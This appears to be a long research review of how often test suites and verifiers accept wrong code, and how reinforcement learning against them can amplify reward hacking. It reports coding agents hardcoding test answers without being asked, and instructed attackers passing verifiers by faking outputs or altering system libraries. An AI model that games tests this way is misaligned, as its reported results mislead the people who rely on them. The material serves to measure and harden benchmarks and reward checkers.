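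The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the developers' own patches that the projects had merged months or years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats the shortfall as noise in the reviews and divides every model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the official tests still gave scores that were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores. METR concludes that roughly half of the patches that pass the tests would not be merged.

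The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers reject good patches at the same rate whoever wrote them and never merge bad ones. The 68% comes from 47 patches, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, a raw merge rate of 34% gives an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The reviewers may also have recognized some of the old patches, which would make 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

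Half is far above the 11.0% that Wang and colleagues estimated, mostly because the two figures measure different things. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was poor. Only the first two make it a false positive, since a test suite should accept a correct patch even if it ignores the project's style. METR found that GPT-5 was noticeably weaker than the Claude models on code quality, and that much of the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 consisted of patches that now passed the tests but still had quality problems.

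However, some rejected patches needed more than finishing touches. METR repeated the analysis, counting a patch as good if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that about 85% of the developers' patches met. The models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores.

The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, which didn't work on the old versions of the repositories, so they judged the patches by reading them. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. Both may have led them to miss bugs. METR also had them review 31 patches that had failed the official tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, so the result is only a rough check on how often the tests reject good patches.

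The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments varied by project, from 18 percentage points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the study can't separate the project's standards from that person's strictness. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects better prompting alone would remove many of the quality problems.

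## Why a rate from a fixed pool can understate what optimization finds

The rates so far come from running test suites on collected programs. Apart from deliberate attempts such as PROBE's edits, nobody wrote those programs to get past a particular suite. When a developer trains a model on the tests, or has a model write a thousand programs and keeps the ones that pass, the resulting programs have been selected for passing. The same suite can have a low false-positive rate on a collected pool and a much higher one on programs selected this way.

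### An average whose weights change

A false-positive rate is a weighted average. Sort the wrong programs by the kind of mistake they make, and let a(k) be the share of programs with mistake k that the suite accepts. If q(k) is the share of the pool's wrong programs that make mistake k, then

false-positive rate on the pool = Σ q(k) · a(k)

A model in training is also a source of programs, some of which it writes often and others almost never. Researchers call it the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over programs. If p(k) is the share of the policy's wrong programs that make mistake k, then

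false-positive rate on the policy = Σ p(k) · a(k)

The suite determines a(k), which stays the same throughout. Training changes p(k), and it tends to raise the share of mistakes that the suite accepts, because those earn reward. Here is a made-up example:

| Mistake | Suite accepts | Share of the pool | Share of a trained model's wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one error | 0% | 80% | 30% |
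| Too slow | 10% | 19% | 30% |
| Handles only the typical case | 90% | 1% | 40% |
| **False-positive rate** | | **2.8%** | **39%** |

A researcher who knew the last column could calculate the 39% from the pool's acceptance rates without running any new tests. That only works for mistakes that the pool contains, and a pool of 100 wrong programs would have a single example of the third mistake.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty reward checkers. They mention a language model that judged answers without a reference answer, and its false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A test suite is a different kind of checker, and no model was being trained against this one. Gupta and Joshi conclude that audits on fixed outputs may understate how many exploitable false positives a policy produces, but they add that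 nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

### Searching

The simplest way to optimize against a suite is to write many programs and keep one that passes. If the suite accepts a share s of a model's wrong attempts at a problem, then n wrong attempts include at least one accepted program with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.1%, which is far below most of the rates in the studies above, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one accepted wrong program, and 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance. The formula treats the attempts as independent, which they rarely are. If the 1,000 attempts contain only 50 distinct programs, the chance is closer to 5%.

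Whether this is harmful depends on how often the model also writes a correct program. Suppose the suite accepts every correct program and the model solves the problem on one attempt in ten. The first program to pass will then be wrong less than 1% of the time, because the model usually writes a correct program long before it writes a wrong one that passes. If the model solves the problem on one attempt in 10,000, the first program to pass will be wrong 91% of the time. Searching longer, as AlphaCode did with a million samples per problem, doesn't change either percentage, but it makes more problems that are too hard for the model count as solved.

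### Reweighting

Training also changes what the model writes next. A simple way to picture it is as a series of rounds, in each of which every strategy's share of the attempts grows or shrinks in proportion to how often it passes. After t rounds,

shortcut attempts / honest attempts = starting ratio × (shortcut's pass rate / honest pass rate)ᵗ

Suppose a shortcut passes the tests 95% of the time but never solves the problem, while an honest strategy passes 40% of the time and is correct whenever it passes. The model starts with one shortcut attempt for every 100 honest ones. If each round of optimization weights the strategies by their pass rates, the ratio of shortcut to honest attempts grows by a factor of 2.375 per round. The ratio is 0.76 after five rounds and 1.8 after six, so by then shortcut attempts outnumber honest ones.

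| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | False-positive rate | Wrong share among accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| 6 | 64% | 71% | 81% |
| 10 | 98% | 94% | 99% |

A careful audit before training would have found a rate of about 1.6%, which would have been accurate for the model at that point.

Real training algorithms are more complicated. In a common one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several programs for a problem, and each is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose a group of eight has one shortcut program, which passes, and seven honest ones, of which three pass. Half the group passes, so each accepted program scores +1 and each rejected one −1. The shortcut averages +1 and the honest strategy averages −1/7, so the update favours the shortcut.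 Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. But the update also makes the three correct programs more likely, so the honest strategy can improve during training, an effect the table does not include.

### What zero accepted programs allows

Suppose a suite rejects all 100 wrong programs in a pool. A suite that accepts 3% of wrong programs would still reject all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3%. By the rule of three, the limit after zero events in n trials is about 3/n. The limits of 14% and 6% given earlier for suites that reject 20 and 50 olympiad solutions come from the same calculation.

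A search that makes many attempts can soon find wrong programs that the suite accepts but a fixed pool misses. If a suite accepts 3% of wrong programs, 100 wrong attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one it accepts. To keep that chance below 5% for 1,000 attempts, the rate would have to be under about 0.005%. By the rule of three, a researcher would need to see the suite reject about 60,000 wrong programs for that one problem, without accepting any, to show that the rate is that low, and contest archives have only hundreds.

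The 3% limit also holds only for programs like the ones in the pool. In the reweighting example, about one wrong program in 60 used the shortcut at the start. About one in five pools of 100 wrong programs would not contain the shortcut. On one of those pools, a suite could have a measured rate of zero and still be at 71% six rounds later.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) shows that a measured rate of zero can be weak evidence that a task's tests are sound. Zhang had a model with 1.5 billion parameters write 16 programs for each task in MBPP, then measured what share of the programs accepted by the original tests failed the much larger extended set mentioned earlier. On one task the share was zero, but only four programs had passed the original tests, and Zhang calculates that the true share could have been as high as 60%. The typical task with a zero had 14 accepted programs,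 so its true share could still have been about 20%. Programs that the model later wrote during training exposed gaps in the original tests on 74 tasks where the audit had found none. These gaps were small, however, and including them left the overall share at about 15%.

### One percent of programs or one percent of problems

A pooled rate of 1% can mean that every suite accepts 1% of the wrong programs for its problem, or that one suite in 100 accepts all of them and the rest accept none. If a model makes 100 wrong attempts at each of 1,000 problems, it will get a wrong program accepted on about 630 problems in the first case and 10 in the second.

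The uneven collection is better by that count, but the tests for its 10 bad problems accept any program. A model can get the reward on its first attempt at these problems without learning anything about the task.

Real suites look more like the uneven case. In Zhang's audit, 143 of the 216 tasks with enough accepted programs to compare had no failures. During training, 45.9% of accepted programs failed the extended tests on the 77 tasks the audit had marked as leaky, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all the failures came from 18 of the 250 suites. A close review found that only 48% of the failing programs were wrong. The rest failed for reasons such as faults in the extended tests. If that proportion holds on the leaky tasks, about 22% of the accepted programs there were wrong.

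This concentration means that fixing a few suites removes much of a dataset's error. It also means that the average rate describes hardly any individual problem, so the search calculation needs each problem's own rate.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates this into four effects. It describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can see only a proxy M, and keeps only the cases where M exceeds a threshold. For a test suite, G is whether a program is correct and M is whether it passes.

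The simplest effect is regressional. If the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, choosing cases with a high M also chooses cases with a lot of noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. With tests, the effect appears as false positives among the accepted programs, and the earlier formula for the wrong share gives their exact proportion.

In their model, though, M has no upper limit, so a regulator can always select harder. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that hard selection does little harm when the gap between M and G follows a normal distribution, but that if extreme gaps are common enough, the cases with the highest M can have a lower G. This part of the theory doesn't carry over to test suites, because a pass is the highest score a suite can give, so selecting again among programs that have already passed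 changes nothing.

Extremal Goodhart is a better match. Selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is wind speed, which depends on height in one way near the ground and in another above the atmospheric boundary layer. The essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that the change can be sudden, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary noise. In the reweighting example, passing is good evidence of correctness among the programs the model writes at first but poor evidence among those it writes after six rounds. This explanation assumes only that the pool came from a different region from the later programs, which a researcher can check by looking at the programs.

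The causal and adversarial effects involve someone acting on the measure. A program that overwrites the test files passes whether or not it is correct, and a pool of ordinary submissions gives no information about such programs. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out adversarial effects because its models weren't capable enough to produce them, and therefore advised caution in extrapolating its results. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial cases involve an agent with its own goals, but under reweighting the shortcut spreads without one because it passes more often.

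### Using the same tests again and again

Machine learning has a related problem with holdout sets, the labelled data held back to estimate a finished classifier's accuracy. The estimate is sound as long as the classifier doesn't depend on the holdout data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst who used the holdout data to choose attributes for a classifier. The data had 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both the training and the holdout data, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. Its accuracy on the 10,000 holdout examples was over 63%.

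Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the same problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. They give the standard guarantee for an analyst who chooses k classifiers before seeing any result on n holdout examples. The chance that any measured error rate is off by more than ε is then at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

For 10,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the chance of an error above 3 percentage points is about 0.03%. The simulated analyst's result was off by 13 points, because earlier holdout results had shaped the classifier.

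A model that trains on a suite's verdicts depends on the tests in the same way, so a pass after much feedback is weaker evidence of correctness than a pass on the first attempt. The guarantee also assumes that holdout examples are drawn independently at random, whereas test writers choose their inputs deliberately. It covers only average accuracy, but a correct program has to be right on every allowed input. The formula therefore can't give a false-positive rate for a test suite.

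The amount of feedback matters too. Dwork's analyst saw 10,000 correlations, while a program author who sees only verdicts learns one bit per attempt. Dwork and colleagues prove a separate bound for yes-or-no answers, and its only assumption about the data is that the holdout set is random from the analyst's point of view. To apply it to tests, suppose that any given wrong program has at most a probability β of passing a suite that its author can't see. Until something passes, every verdict is "fail", so the author could have listed all the attempts in advance. The chance that m wrong attempts include a pass is then at most m·β, however the author uses the feedback. Once a program has passed, the author can return to it, and the bound loosens quickly with each further pass.

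This is a real argument for hiding tests, but it applies only when the verdict is all the feedback given. A judge that reports "wrong answer on test 5" reveals more, and an agent that can read the test file sees every test. Training also returns to the same problem many times, so it soon goes past the first pass. Blum and Hardt show that the error of a Kaggle-style leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions in the worst case, but they found little overfitting in the real competition they analysed.

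### When the pool's rate is too high

A pool can also contain mistakes that a strong model never makes. Suppose a suite has no large inputs, so it accepts slow programs and rejects all other wrong ones. If 15% of the wrong programs in an archive are too slow, the suite's false-positive rate on that archive is 15%. He and colleagues found roughly this share among contestants. On programs from a model that always picks a fast algorithm but sometimes gets an edge case wrong, the rate is zero. Deliberately difficult pools such as TC-Bench can overstate the rate for the same reason.

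Stronger models may not always do better here. Their remaining mistakes may be subtler, as the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 in Gupta and Joshi's example suggests.

A second objection is that correct solutions may be easier to find than shortcuts. The six-round calculation assumes that the honest strategy passes 40% of the time throughout training. If its pass rate instead rises by 10 percentage points a round until it always passes, the shortcut's share peaks at about 11% of attempts and then slowly falls. A shortcut that passes only 30% of the time never gains share, because the honest strategy already does better. How much a shortcut spreads on each problem therefore depends on whether it passes more often than the model's honest attempts, and for how long. The risk is greatest on problems where honest attempts almost never pass, because even a poor shortcut passes more often there.

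In controlled experiments, training sometimes made models exploit a planted fault more often and sometimes less often. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that deliberately accepted some wrong answers. With one such fault, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. But when the checker rewarded an uncommon phrase that tended to appear with wrong answers, the phrase became rarer during training, although the checker accepted every output that contained it. The reweighting model predicts that the phrase would become more common. In a real network, learning to solve the task also changes how often the model uses a phrase, and this can outweigh the effect of rewarding it.

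In Zhang's training runs on real tests, the share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests didn't rise over 400 to 800 steps, which also counts against a simple prediction that it would grow with training. The models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for models much better at finding shortcuts.

A fixed pool can't show which case applies to a given model. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the false-positive rate on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which requires an independent source of labels such as stronger tests or human review. The sample has to be large enough to include a shortcut while it is still rare. If one attempt in 101 uses the shortcut, as in the example above, a sample of 50 programs has about a 61% chance of containing no examples of it, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance.

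## Wrong patches found by attackers who try to pass the tests

A sample of a few hundred programs can reveal a shortcut that a model already uses occasionally. To find shortcuts that don't appear in the sample, researchers tell a language model to write a patch that passes a task's tests without solving the problem. If the patch passes, they still have to show that it is wrong, because the model may have solved the task after all. A task is hackable if its tests accept at least one wrong patch, so the share of hackable tasks is an affected-problem rate.

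PROBE also produced wrong patches meant to pass the tests, but it made them by introducing errors into the developers' fix, while an attacker can write any patch.

### The same tests and two attackers

Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 22 from the astronomy library astropy and 27 from Django. Rajan gave the attacking model the issue, the tests that the patch had to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, with a note that the exploit must not be this fix. The model wrote up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Rajan ran the patches it rated 7 out of 10 or higher.

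Rajan then discarded any passing patch whose changed lines matched those of the reference patch, apart from spacing and comments. Rajan ran each remaining patch and the reference on the same few inputs, as in the check of SWE-smith's training data, and counted a task as hackable if a passing patch gave a different result from the reference on any input.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable, counting only inputs the issue describes |
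|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference hidden (mean of three runs) | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests are the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. It also depends on the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in its three runs, and 35 (71%) in at least one run. Six of the 35 were hacked in only one run, so a fourth run would probably have added one or two more.

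As in the earlier comparisons with a reference patch, a different result isn't always an error. Rajan read the 18 Sonnet 4 patches that differed from the reference and judged 11 of them, on eight tasks, to be real hacks. On six of those tasks, the patch recognized or copied a name or value from the tests, and on the other two it applied a rule too broadly. The other seven patches were borderline. Three of them changed Django's `escape()` but not the matching code in `urlize()`, an omission that Li and colleagues counted as an error.

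Nobody read the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the reference, so the 21.8% is safer than the 57.8% as an estimate of how many tasks accept a patch that doesn't do what the issue asks. Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark, because the 49 tasks come from two of its 12 projects.

### When the exploit is the real fix

The reference check matters most when the attacker can't see the reference. When Rajan repeated the three Sonnet 5.5 runs without showing the model the 30 lines of the reference, 28 of the 91 passing patches (31%) were the developers' own fix, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see them. The model had labeled one of its supposed exploits a "minimal true fix". Without the check, the average hackability rate with the reference hidden would have been 49% instead of 32%.

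When a bug needs only a line or two of new code, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often correct. The model may also have seen the benchmark's fixes in its training data. Rajan's runs can't distinguish between these explanations for correct patches, but both make the attack success rate too high if nobody checks whether the passing patches are wrong.

A larger audit found the same problem in terminal tasks, where an agent works at a command line, for example to configure a server or repair a script, and a program called a verifier then inspects the result. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three models attack five collections of these tasks. The prompt asked for shortcuts, but a quarter of the 4,848 attempts that passed the verifier were proper solutions.

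The share of proper solutions differed widely between attackers. Counts for the same attempts in *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) put it at 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, 13% for GPT-5.4 and 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 may have been better at the tasks or less prone to cheating. In either case, its pass rate alone would be little evidence of how good the verifiers are.

### Do models score higher on hackable tasks?

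If weak tests inflate scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than other tasks. Rajan checked this with 134 public submissions to SWE-bench. On average, the submissions passed 63.5% of the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run, compared with 25.7% of the rest. Among tasks that people had rated equally difficult, the gap was 28.6 percentage points, and 130 of the 134 submissions had a higher pass rate on the hacked tasks.

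That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because every submission was tested on the same 49 tasks. If the 28 tasks happened to be easy, they would be easy for nearly every submission. Rajan therefore drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty and patch size. At most one of those sets had as large a gap.

But a task can only be hackable if the attacker can get a patch through its tests. Sonnet 5.5 got some patch, right or wrong, through the tests on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. The gap for these 32 tasks is 27.1 points, close to the 28.6 points for the hackable tasks alone. When the random sets also had to match on whether the attacker could pass the task, 9% of them had a gap of at least 28.6 points. Pooling the three runs gave a clearer result. For the 29 tasks hacked in at least two runs, the gap was 30.9 points, and only 1.4% of matched random sets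 had a gap at least that large.

Rajan concludes that weak tests have a real but modest effect on scores after accounting for how easy a task is to pass. The effect could be larger, because weak tests are one reason a task is easy to pass, and matching on passability removes that part of the effect along with the influence of easy bugs. The comparison is also limited because, of the 39 tasks that the attacker passed in at least one run, 35 were hackable and only four were not.

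The gap is also a poor way to check an audit. The 14 tasks that Sonnet 4 passed had a gap of 14.1 points, which fell to 7.6 after Rajan removed the three where the only passing patches were the true fix. The uncorrected list looked better because tasks that a model can solve correctly raise the pass rate as much as badly tested ones do.

### An audit of terminal tasks

Zhong and colleagues report that 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16%, were hackable. The total of 1,968 includes some tasks twice because the five collections overlap. Bercovich and colleagues report that 1,860 tasks were attacked, which makes the rate 17%.

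The attackers saw the task description but not the verifier's code. The team first ran more than 40,000 attempts, then ran more on the 395 tasks where an attempt seemed to have worked. A language model judged whether each passing attempt was a hack. People checked the first 49 tasks with at least one confirmed hack and found no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of the hackable tasks could still be false alarms.

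In about 62% of the successful hacks, the agent produced a solution that had the right form but did no real work. In about 12%, it replaced or altered system programs or standard libraries. Some hacks did both. More test inputs can catch empty solutions, but they don't help if the agent controls a program that the verifier relies on. In that case, the verifier has to run somewhere the agent can't reach.

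*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, reports a different number of hackable tasks, 409 (22%), from the same 3,632 successful hacks. For one collection, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The number of hacks didn't change, so the difference presumably comes from how the team matched tasks that appear in several collections.

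Zeng and colleagues also ran newer attackers on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts per task. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Attacker | Can't see the verifier's code | Can read the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.3% | 95.1% |

The strongest attacker succeeded on more than twice as many tasks as the weakest without the code, but the three were nearly equal with it. Most of these verifiers therefore had a gap that even Gemini could exploit once it had the code, and its 37.3% success rate without the code mostly reflected how hard the gap was to find. The team kept only tasks that a smaller model could solve and that had checked solutions, so the tasks were not a random sample.

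The team then had the smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, attack and repair the verifiers for up to 15 rounds. Afterwards, Opus 5's attacks succeeded on 17.6% of the tasks without the code and 71.6% with it. Its success rate on honest attempts barely changed, so the repaired verifiers were still accepting honest solutions.

### Attacks and ordinary use on the same benchmark

Attack rates count tasks instead of patches, so they are hard to compare with the rates in earlier sections. On DeepSWE, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%) in two attempts per task, one with only the information a normal agent gets and one with the tests as well. Rajan counted a hack only if the patch failed an added test that the reference patch passed. In ordinary use, 12 of 1,344 accepted leaderboard patches (0.9%) were wrong.

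Most of the nearly tenfold gap between the two rates comes from their different units. The 1,344 patches covered 103 tasks, and the 12 wrong ones were on eight of those tasks, so ordinary use produced an accepted wrong patch on 7.8% of tasks, about the same as the attack rate. Rajan ran the new tests on all 437 accepted patches for those eight tasks, from every model on the leaderboard, and only 31 failed.

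The attacks and the ordinary models probably got wrong patches accepted on different tasks. Rajan left out tasks that were already fixed or excluded, and these were probably the nine hacked tasks, since 112 minus 9 is 103. If so, the attacks missed all eight tasks on which ordinary models got a wrong patch accepted, and at least 17 of the 112 tasks (15%) accept a wrong patch.

The attacks found more on SWE-bench Pro V2, a revised benchmark whose maintainers had spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 original tasks. Rajan confirmed a hack on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. On another 35, a patch passed, but the checks didn't show whether it was wrong.

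### Agents that nobody told to cheat

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often coding agents game tests without being asked to. They gave the agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with the problem statement, a test file and the script that runs the tests. The agents could read and edit everything in the folder. Gabor and colleagues withheld 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem, without telling the agents.

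Clear cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hardcoded test answers on three of them, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, on one, and Google's Gemini CLI on none. The other nine problems had tests that broke the problem's rules or rejected valid answers. On those, Codex hardcoded test answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a small sample, but agents seem much more likely to game tests when an honest solution can't pass.

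A less obvious but more common fault was to handle only part of the problem, for example by solving small inputs correctly and giving a fixed answer for large ones. Claude Code wrote such a program on 30 of the 145 sound problems, and most of these programs failed even the visible tests.

Of the 70 Claude Code programs that passed the visible tests, nine (13%) were wrong, including two honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The held-out tests caught six. The other three were partial solutions that passed every test, because the held-out tests came from the same suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Held-out tests therefore work well against programs that memorize the visible answers, but less well against programs that exploit a kind of input missing from the whole suite. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading the code did better. GPT-5 missed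 none of the known cases and raised one false alarm on the sound problems, though contest programs are short and probably easier to judge than repository patches.

### An older search that returned mostly wrong patches

Researchers in automated program repair ran into the problem of weak tests years before language models could write patches. The repair system GenProg made random changes to a faulty program, kept the variants that passed more tests, and stopped when one passed them all. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

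Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch gave the right output on the suite's own inputs. Some of the test scripts checked only that the program finished without an error code, so a program that printed the wrong answer could pass. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 were equivalent to deleting part of the program or making it stop early. If the only failing test exercises a feature that no other test covers, removing the feature can be enough to pass.

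Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for two. When they reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly, with tests added to catch those patches, it found no patches. The added tests ruled out the wrong patches, but GenProg's random changes were still unlikely to produce correct ones.

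Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, counted the test-passing patches, both correct and wrong, that two stronger systems, SPR and Prophet, could generate. They used the 69 of the 105 cases that were real bugs, since the other 36 were deliberate changes to the software. The systems could generate no correct patch for 45 of the bugs, and at most four for each of the other 24. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and up to a thousand times. For the PHP interpreter, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other program in the study, they were only tens of times more common.

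When the systems could make more kinds of change, their search spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but they often found fewer correct patches. The extra candidates used up the time limit, and a wrong patch was more likely to pass the tests first and end the search.

With 200 wrong passing patches for every correct one, a search in random order would return a correct one first about once in 200 tries. Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 15 of the 19 bugs it could fix with its standard set of changes, because it tried patches resembling past human fixes first. Language models also learn from human code, which may be why only about a tenth of their accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong.

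### How far an instructed attacker stands in for a trained model

An attacker told to cheat may not predict how a model will behave in training. In Rajan's main experiment, the attacker also saw the tests and part of the reference patch, while a model in training usually sees neither and isn't told to look for shortcuts. Hiding only the reference patch cut the hackability rate from 57.8% to 32.0%. EvilGenie also found little deliberate cheating on problems with sound tests, even though the agents could read most of the tests.

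An attack rate can't predict how many rewards a model will earn dishonestly, because a task counts as hackable after one success, however rare the patch would be in ordinary use. The rate is also weaker evidence for tasks that only an attacker with the verifier's code could hack. In Rajan's attacks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, two of the 62 tasks were hackable, and both required that code.

But an attacker with three patches per task also has far fewer tries than a model in training, which may attempt each task many times and gets a reward whenever a patch passes. With enough attempts, even a shortcut that turns up once in a thousand is likely to appear, as the search calculation showed. Wrong patches can also pass without any instruction to cheat. Nobody told GenProg to delete features, and the leaderboard models that got wrong patches accepted on DeepSWE were presumably trying to solve the tasks.

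A failed attack is weak evidence that the tests are sound. Rajan had an agent spend up to an hour attacking each task in Terminal-Bench-Science, whose graders check scientific results such as fitted parameters. None of the 61 attacks that finished passed the graders. Rajan then corrupted the reference solutions' outputs in known ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, and ran them through the graders. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that accepted a map with every value 34% too large. A model could earn full reward on these tasks with an inaccurate solution, without looking for a shortcut.

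## What happens when a model is trained against the tests

A successful attack shows that a task's tests accept some wrong program. A training run is needed to show whether a model rewarded by those tests starts to write such programs more often. This requires two checkers, one that gives the reward and a more accurate one that judges the same outputs. The clearest experiments use arithmetic because the right answer is always available. There is less evidence on code, and most of it measures only the model's skill at the end of training.

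### Faults planted in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, each for 500 steps with 256 answers per step. They set the difficulty so that both models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a sound checker.

They then planted faults in the checker. One version accepted any answer within a certain relative error of the right one. Another accepted any output that contained a chosen word, whatever the answer. A correct checker also ran on the same outputs but did not affect the reward, so the researchers could calculate the false-positive rate at every step.

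Accepting near misses caused the rise to almost 1 by about step 50. Training then stalled because the algorithm scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. When every answer earns the reward, every score is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Accuracy levelled off below what it reached with the sound checker.

The effect of the word fault depended on which word earned the reward. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% when "Certainly" earned the reward, and 0.6% when "python" did. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. The model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like Python code and made up its output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

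### Which faults spread

Two factors governed the outcome. One is how often the rewarded behaviour appears before training. The other is whether that behaviour tends to accompany right answers, which Egashira and colleagues measure with the conditional advantage:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all outputs y that contain the trigger t

Here A*(y) is the group-relative score that y would get from the sound checker. Suppose two of four answers to a question are right, so the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears only in the two right answers, its conditional advantage is +1. If it appears in one right and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is 0.

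The team repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and one training run for each.

| Trigger before training | Tends to come with right answers | Tends to come with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Accuracy levels off early | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare | Phrase spreads, and accuracy levels off | Phrase fades, with little effect |

This table omits the false-positive rate at the start of training, which can be a misleading guide to how training ends. In one test, the team halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted by allowing only answers on one side of the true value. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training ended worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate. So the test suite with the lower measured false-positive rate isn't always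 the safer reward.

Models that would have plateaued kept improving when a sound checker replaced the faulty one on one training step in ten. The false-positive rate still rose to 1 in most cases, but the faulty checker then rewarded every answer equally and did no further harm, while the models kept learning from the steps with the sound checker. Preventing this collapse required the sound checker on every second step. A developer could use a slow but thorough test suite in the same way, though this experiment covered only arithmetic.

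### Reward without correctness

Ray found a similar gap between reward and correctness in a much simpler setup. The study used two optimizers that chose among ready-made completions, and it trained no language model. One optimizer kept and mutated the completions that earned reward, and the other adjusted a probability for each completion. The tasks called for short arithmetic answers or tool calls written in JSON, a structured text format. Each task had a faulty checker and a strict one.

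| Task and optimizer | Reward from the faulty checker | Share actually correct | Share correct when the strict checker gave the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, search | 97% | 15% | 76% |
| Arithmetic, adjusted probabilities | 97% | 17% | 91% |
| Tool calls, search | 100% | 15% | 79% |
| Tool calls, adjusted probabilities | 100% | 18% | 92% |

The gap between reward and correctness is 80 to 85 percentage points with the faulty checkers. Ray also reports a gap of zero with the strict checkers, but this is true by design because the strict checker is also the measure of correctness.

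Most of the gap was probably there from the start. In a separate test, random queries found a wrong completion that earned the reward within two tries in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. At that rate, about three in four completions in the arithmetic pool were already exploits, so the optimizer had little left to find. The study shows that a faulty checker can't steer a search towards correct answers, but it provides less evidence about how a language model would find an exploit that it rarely writes.

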